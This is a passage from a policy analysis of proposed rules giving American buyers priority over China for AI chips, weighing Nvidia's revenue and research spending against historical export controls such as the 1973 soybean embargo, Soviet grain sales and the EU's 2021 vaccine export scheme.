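American cloud companies would benefit most. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter. If the chips that China didn't get went to other customers in the same proportions, those companies would receive about 56% of them by value. Most of the rest would go to smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses.

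Companies headquartered in the United States would probably get more of the chips than older figures suggest. They accounted for 78% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, compared with American Action Forum's figure of 47% for 2024. Some of the remainder reaches American users too. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 came from chips for end customers in the United States and Europe. However, American companies may install their chips abroad, so selling them more chips doesn't always increase computing power in the United States.

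Some of what chip makers lose would go to their American customers. If Nvidia cut its American price by $3,000 to match a discount for China, its American customers would save what Nvidia lost. But if Nvidia had to sell a chip to an American for $25,000 instead of to a Chinese buyer for $40,000, the United States as a whole would lose $15,000 of foreign money on each chip and gain the use of the chip. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the chip's value to American security and to the company that uses it.

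### How much research spending is at risk

Howell and American Action Forum both argue that lower foreign sales would leave chip makers with less money for research. Neither estimates how much research a priority rule would prevent. American Action Forum cites estimates that if American chip makers retreated from international markets, South Korean companies would gain $21 billion in sales, European companies $15 billion and Taiwanese companies $14 billion. It doesn't explain how these figures were calculated or who paid for the work.

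These numbers are a poor guide to the cost of a priority rule for AI chips. Putting China last is much less drastic than withdrawing from foreign markets. South Korea's large share also suggests that the estimates include memory and other ordinary chips, since South Korean companies sell far more of those than of AI processors.

According to its accounts, Nvidia spent $6.3 billion, or 7.7% of its revenue, on research and development in the quarter to April 2026. If research spending fell in proportion to revenue, losing the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China would have reduced it by about $185 million a quarter, or 3%. This rough estimate is probably too high, because Nvidia could have replaced at least some of the sales.

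Research spending doesn't seem to follow Chinese sales. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by 21%, while its research spending rose by about 44%. The company also has plenty of cash. It reported returning $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, about three times its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research. Losing a few billion dollars in Chinese sales would hardly stop it from funding a promising research project.

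Priority rules could cause more trouble for a smaller chip maker. AMD's data-centre revenue is less than a twelfth of Nvidia's, yet it has to develop new chips often enough to keep up. Even so, AMD's AI chip sales in China have been small. If it spent a fifth of its revenue on research, the $100 million of MI308 sales it expected in early 2026 would have funded $20 million of research.

Howell also worries about how chip makers use their engineers, because export controls have led American companies to design weaker chips for foreign markets. Howell calls this "innovation in reverse". Companies design these chips to meet performance limits, so a rule based only on priority would remove the reason to make them. The January rule and the AI OVERWATCH Act both keep performance limits, so chip makers would still have some reason to design weaker models for China, though the January rule's volume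 cap makes this less worthwhile.

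## What happened when governments put home buyers first for other goods

American law has let the government limit exports of scarce goods since at least 1949. These limits, called *short-supply controls*, are meant to protect buyers at home, not national security. In 1973 the Commerce Department thought it could impose them only if a good was scarce in the United States, its price was rising fast and unusual foreign demand was the cause, according to *U.S. Actions Needed To Cope With Commodity Shortages*, a 1974 report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

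The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Short Supply Controls* cover few goods today: petroleum products, unprocessed western red cedar and horses exported by sea. BIS restricts AI chips on security grounds, although under its January 2026 rule it also considers whether Americans would face a shortage.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows temporary export limits to relieve critical shortages, but as GAO explains, these limits must generally treat foreign countries alike. A priority rule that puts China last and does not restrict sales to Japan would be hard to reconcile with that condition. Washington would probably have to defend the rule as a security measure rather than as shortage relief.

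### The soybean embargo of 1973

Soybeans were the main source of protein in American animal feed. Colussi, Coppess and colleagues (2025) recount in *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* that the anchovy catch off Peru failed in the winter of 1972–73, which removed a competing source of protein. A weaker dollar also made American soybeans cheaper for foreigners. The Nixon administration had frozen retail meat prices, so American livestock farmers could not pass on the higher cost of feed. Foreign farmers could, and they bought record quantities of American soybeans.

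On 13 June 1973 the US government began requiring exporters to report their foreign orders. On 27 June it stopped all exports of soybeans, cottonseed and their products. The full embargo lasted five days. From 2 July exporters could get licences to ship half the soybeans and 40% of the soybean meal they still owed under each contract. The government lifted all controls on 1 October, when a good harvest was certain.

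Cutting the soybean contracts kept 33 million bushels, or about 900,000 tonnes, in the United States. The average price farmers received fell from $10 a bushel in June to $6.69 in July, then rose to $8.99 in August. Controls on scrap steel did even less for buyers. They began in July 1973 and were still in force on 1 April 1974, when scrap cost $141.67 a ton, up from $79.50 in mid-November.

Some of the benefit went to exporters. A company that had bought beans for export in January at $4.49 a bushel could resell them at home in July for about $8.60. On all 33 million bushels, the gain would have been $136 million. The real figure was lower because some exporters had bought in early June at $10 or more and lost money. Officials had considered auctioning the export licences, which would have given the windfall to the Treasury. The 25% tariff on H200s bound for China similarly gives the Treasury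 part of the gain from those sales.

The government also had poor information. The Agriculture Department insisted until June that there were enough soybeans, while the Commerce Department's new reports showed that exporters had promised more than the country could spare. But about a fifth of the reported soybean and meal contracts named no final destination. Agriculture officials believed that many of these beans would never be exported, because traders who feared controls had ordered extra, which made the shortage look worse than it was.

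Under S. 3150, the November 2025 text of the GAIN AI Act, American buyers could inflate a backlog in the same way by documenting orders for more chips than they need.

The government had too few people to run the controls. In August 1973 the Commerce office in charge had 66 staff working on shortages, 46 of them temporary. It audited ten companies that accounted for more than 80% of expected farm exports and found mostly clerical errors. Its enforcement staff had no part in writing the regulations, which didn't properly define an export contract for scrap steel. GAO concluded that some of the rules were unenforceable as a result.

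### What Japan did next

Japan imported nearly all its soybeans, about nine tenths of them from the United States, but it got no warning of the embargo. On 20 June, a week before the embargo began, the agriculture secretary had told the American ambassador to Japan that export licensing was "only in the thinking stage".

Japanese companies looked for other suppliers and helped pay for soybean-processing plants in Brazil. But Japan soon relied on American beans more than before, as the table shows (figures from Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, 1983, in *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports*).

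| Year | Japan's soybean imports, thousand tonnes | From the United States | From Brazil | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 3,396 | 3,126 | 0 | 92% |
| 1973 | 3,635 | 3,210 | 185 | 88% |
| 1974 | 3,244 | 2,924 | 82 | 90% |
| 1978 | 4,260 | 4,143 | 2 | 97% |
| 1982 | 4,344 | 4,196 | 0 | 97% |

Brazil did better in soybean meal, with 44% of Japan's imports by 1982, though Japan bought very little meal.

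### How much of Brazil's growth came from the embargo

Brazil's share of the world's soybean production rose from less than 4% in 1970 to more than 23% by the end of the 1980s, according to Warnken's *A influência da política econômica na expansão da soja no Brasil*. Brazil now exports far more soybeans than the United States. CNN (2019) quotes the popular explanation that the embargo "created the Brazilian soybean industry".

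The supposed link is Japanese money. Japan and Brazil ran a joint programme, Prodecer, from 1979 to 2001 to farm the Cerrado, a vast savannah whose soils had seemed too poor for crops. *Evaluation of Prodecer*, published by JICA, the Japanese aid agency that took part, puts the total investment at $563 million. The programme opened 345,000 hectares, only 3.5% of the Cerrado land that farmers brought under annual crops.

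Brazil had also begun developing the Cerrado without Japan's help. The state of Minas Gerais started settling farmers there in 1973, and the federal government followed with a larger programme in 1975. In 2001 the USDA Economic Research Service credited the growth of Brazil's soybean industry to rising world demand in the 1960s and 1970s and to strong support from the Brazilian government. High prices also encouraged planting, and soybeans had already reached $10 a bushel before the embargo.

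The programme did more than the area of land suggests, since it also paid for research and showed other farmers what would grow. JICA calls it a "catalyst", although the agency was judging its own work. *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* lists the embargo fifth among the causes of Brazil's rise but argues that growth would have been slower without Japan's help. Even Colussi and colleagues, who think the embargo had far-reaching effects, accept that the joint programme did little for production in the 1970s.

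The American share of world exports of soybeans and soybean products fell from 80% in 1973/74 to 61% in 1982/83, while American exports rose from 24.7 million tonnes to more than 38 million. With an 80% share of the same market, the United States would have sold about 12 million tonnes more in 1982/83. That is an upper limit on the sales lost to the embargo that year, because the embargo can explain only part of the difference. *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986), from the USDA Economic Research Service, found that the short embargoes of the 1970s had "little lasting effect" on trade, prices or farm income.

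The embargo most likely sped up an expansion that had already begun, so it is weak evidence that three months of export limits can create a foreign competitor. It is better evidence that such limits can lead a customer to help fund a competitor.

### Grain for the Soviet Union

Japan was an ally, but the United States also held back grain from a rival, the Soviet Union, when it feared shortages at home. In October 1974 the president asked two grain companies to cancel contracts for 3.2 million tonnes of corn and wheat. In 1975 the government asked companies to stop new sales until it knew the size of the American harvest.

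American grain exports to the Soviet Union fell from 15.4 million tonnes in 1973 to 4.1 million in 1974, then recovered to 18.4 million by 1979. The American share of Soviet grain imports was higher in 1979 than in 1973. This was partly because a five-year agreement signed in 1975 committed the Soviet Union to regular purchases.

The grain embargo of 1980 had a very different result. President Carter imposed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when American farmers had plenty to sell. Argentina, Canada and Europe filled the gap. Between 1978/79 and 1982/83, the American share of Soviet wheat and coarse grain imports fell from 74% to 19%. When the two governments negotiated a new agreement in 1983, the Soviets insisted on dropping a clause that had let Washington stop sales to them during a shortage.

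These cases suggest that a rival with few other suppliers may resume buying after a short interruption, but they don't show that it would keep buying if it were served last for years.

Congress later gave farm exporters some protection. Under an amendment that took effect in January 1983, the president may not block farm exports that a company has already contracted to deliver within 270 days of an embargo, as Lipovsky and colleagues note. Chip makers have no comparable protection, and the original versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have cancelled existing licences for China.

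### The European Union's vaccine authorisations

By January 2021 the European Union had ordered COVID-19 vaccines in advance, but manufacturers were delivering fewer doses than planned. From 30 January a company needed permission to export vaccines made in the EU. It applied to the member state where the vaccines were made, which had two working days to draft a decision and could take two more. The European Commission appeared to have the final word, according to Covington's *EU adopts export authorization scheme for COVID-19 vaccines and their active substances* (2021).

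Under a European Commission regulation (2021), approval to export vaccines depended on whether the quantity threatened the EU's own advance contracts with vaccine makers. Applicants also had to report how many doses they had distributed in each member state since 1 December 2020.

By 12 October 2021, EU officials had approved more than 2,700 requests to export vaccines, covering 832 million doses for 57 destinations, and refused one, according to *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (2021) by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Japan was the largest recipient. The refusal stopped AstraZeneca from sending doses to Australia, The Brussels Times reports in *EU continues to export vaccines, no new refusals*.

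One refusal can't have added much to Europe's supply. The scheme may have done more by discouraging companies from applying while they were behind on EU deliveries, but we can't tell from the published totals. In March the Commission admitted that EU citizens were still not getting vaccines on time. It then told officials to consider whether the destination country restricted its own exports, and how that country's epidemic and vaccine supply compared with the EU's (EEAS's *Commission strengthens transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021)). It also extended the scheme to 17 previously exempt countries but still exempted supplies for 92 poorer ones, EUbusiness reports.

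Partners objected more to the EU's power to block vaccine exports than to how officials used it. Lee reported that the World Health Organization worried the scheme would hold up vaccine shipments (*EU Approves All Applied COVID-19 Vaccine Exports*). In February 2021, Guarascio expected the early approvals to calm other governments (*EU approves COVID-19 vaccine export to UK, US, Japan, China, Gulf countries*). The scheme ended on 31 December 2021, and the EU replaced it with a system that only monitored exports.

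The European Commission had negotiated the EU's vaccine contracts, so it knew what each company owed and could see when deliveries were late. BIS, by contrast, would have to get this kind of information about chip orders from Nvidia or its customers.

The wording of the test for blocking exports also mattered. EEAS's *Commission extends transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) acknowledged that some deliveries to the EU were persistently late. Under a backlog test like the one in S. 3150, a late delivery would have blocked all of the supplier's exports. The EU instead judged whether each export endangered its contracts, so it could let hundreds of millions of doses leave. The EU's test is closer to the delay test in the January 2026 rule on the H200.

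### Priority orders for chips

A government can also help particular buyers by moving their orders to the front of the line, as the United States does with rated orders under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon rates most of its contracts, so many of the chips in American weapons already get priority. No administration has publicly used rated orders to reserve AI chips for ordinary American companies. During the car-chip shortage of 2021, the Biden administration threatened to use the Act to make chip companies disclose information, but it didn't order them to serve carmakers first.

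Rated orders would work poorly for AI chips because they bind Nvidia and other companies in the United States, but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the memory makers' factories in South Korea.

Priority ratings can hurt foreign buyers even without a formal limit on exports. In 2021 American vaccine makers used ratings to get scarce materials such as filters and bioreactor bags. The Serum Institute of India, which made vaccines for much of the developing world, complained that it could not get supplies. Washington sent the institute some materials and in June removed the ratings for three vaccines that Americans were not yet using.

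The EU Chips Act of 2023 created a similar power. If EU governments declare a chip crisis, the Commission can require certain chip factories to put orders for critical sectors, such as health care and defence, ahead of their other contracts. The power applies mainly to factories that have received special status or public support. EU governments did not declare a crisis in late 2025, when a dispute over the Dutch chip maker Nexperia left carmakers short of simple chips. The power would help little with AI chips, because Europe does not make the most advanced processors or high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

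### How closely these cases match AI chips

| Case | Length of the shortage | Other suppliers | Who came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans, 1973 | Months, until the next harvest | Few at first, then Brazil | Partners, especially Japan |
| Grain, 1974–75 | Two poor or uncertain harvests | Few at first, then several | A rival, the Soviet Union |
| EU vaccines, 2021 | Less than a year | A few other producing countries | Mostly partners |
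| US vaccine materials, 2021 | Months | Few | Partners, including India |
| AI chips, 2026 | At least until January 2028, on Nvidia's forecast | Huawei, which is short of memory | A rival, China, with allies unranked |

The biggest difference between these cases and AI chips is the length of the shortage. Farmers can plant more soybeans within a year, and vaccine makers increased production within months. The 1973 controls ended before Japan could have built up another supplier, so it went back to American beans. A priority rule for AI chips could keep Chinese companies waiting for two years or more, long enough for them to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips. On this point, the old cases probably make a priority rule look safer than it is.

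China would, however, have more trouble replacing American chips than Japan had replacing American soybeans. Brazil had land to grow soybeans, and the United States couldn't stop it from buying tractors, whereas export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Beijing's plan to replace American chips is also older than any priority rule, so the rule would change its plans less than the embargo changed Tokyo's.

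In 1973, the price freeze on meat also left American livestock farmers unable to outbid foreign buyers for feed. American cloud companies are free to offer Nvidia more money, and most already get served first without a law requiring it. Start-ups that can't match a Chinese offer are in a position more like the farmers'.

Japan's reaction is a better guide to how American allies would respond than to how China would. Losing Japan's trust hurt the United States and brought no security benefit, whereas many supporters of a priority rule would accept losing Chinese customers. But the rules proposed so far do not rank allied buyers, and the November 2026 rule on remote access has already interrupted Nvidia's shipments to South-East Asia. Governments there are in much the same position as Japan in 1973, because they depend on one country's product and Washington can change the terms at short notice.
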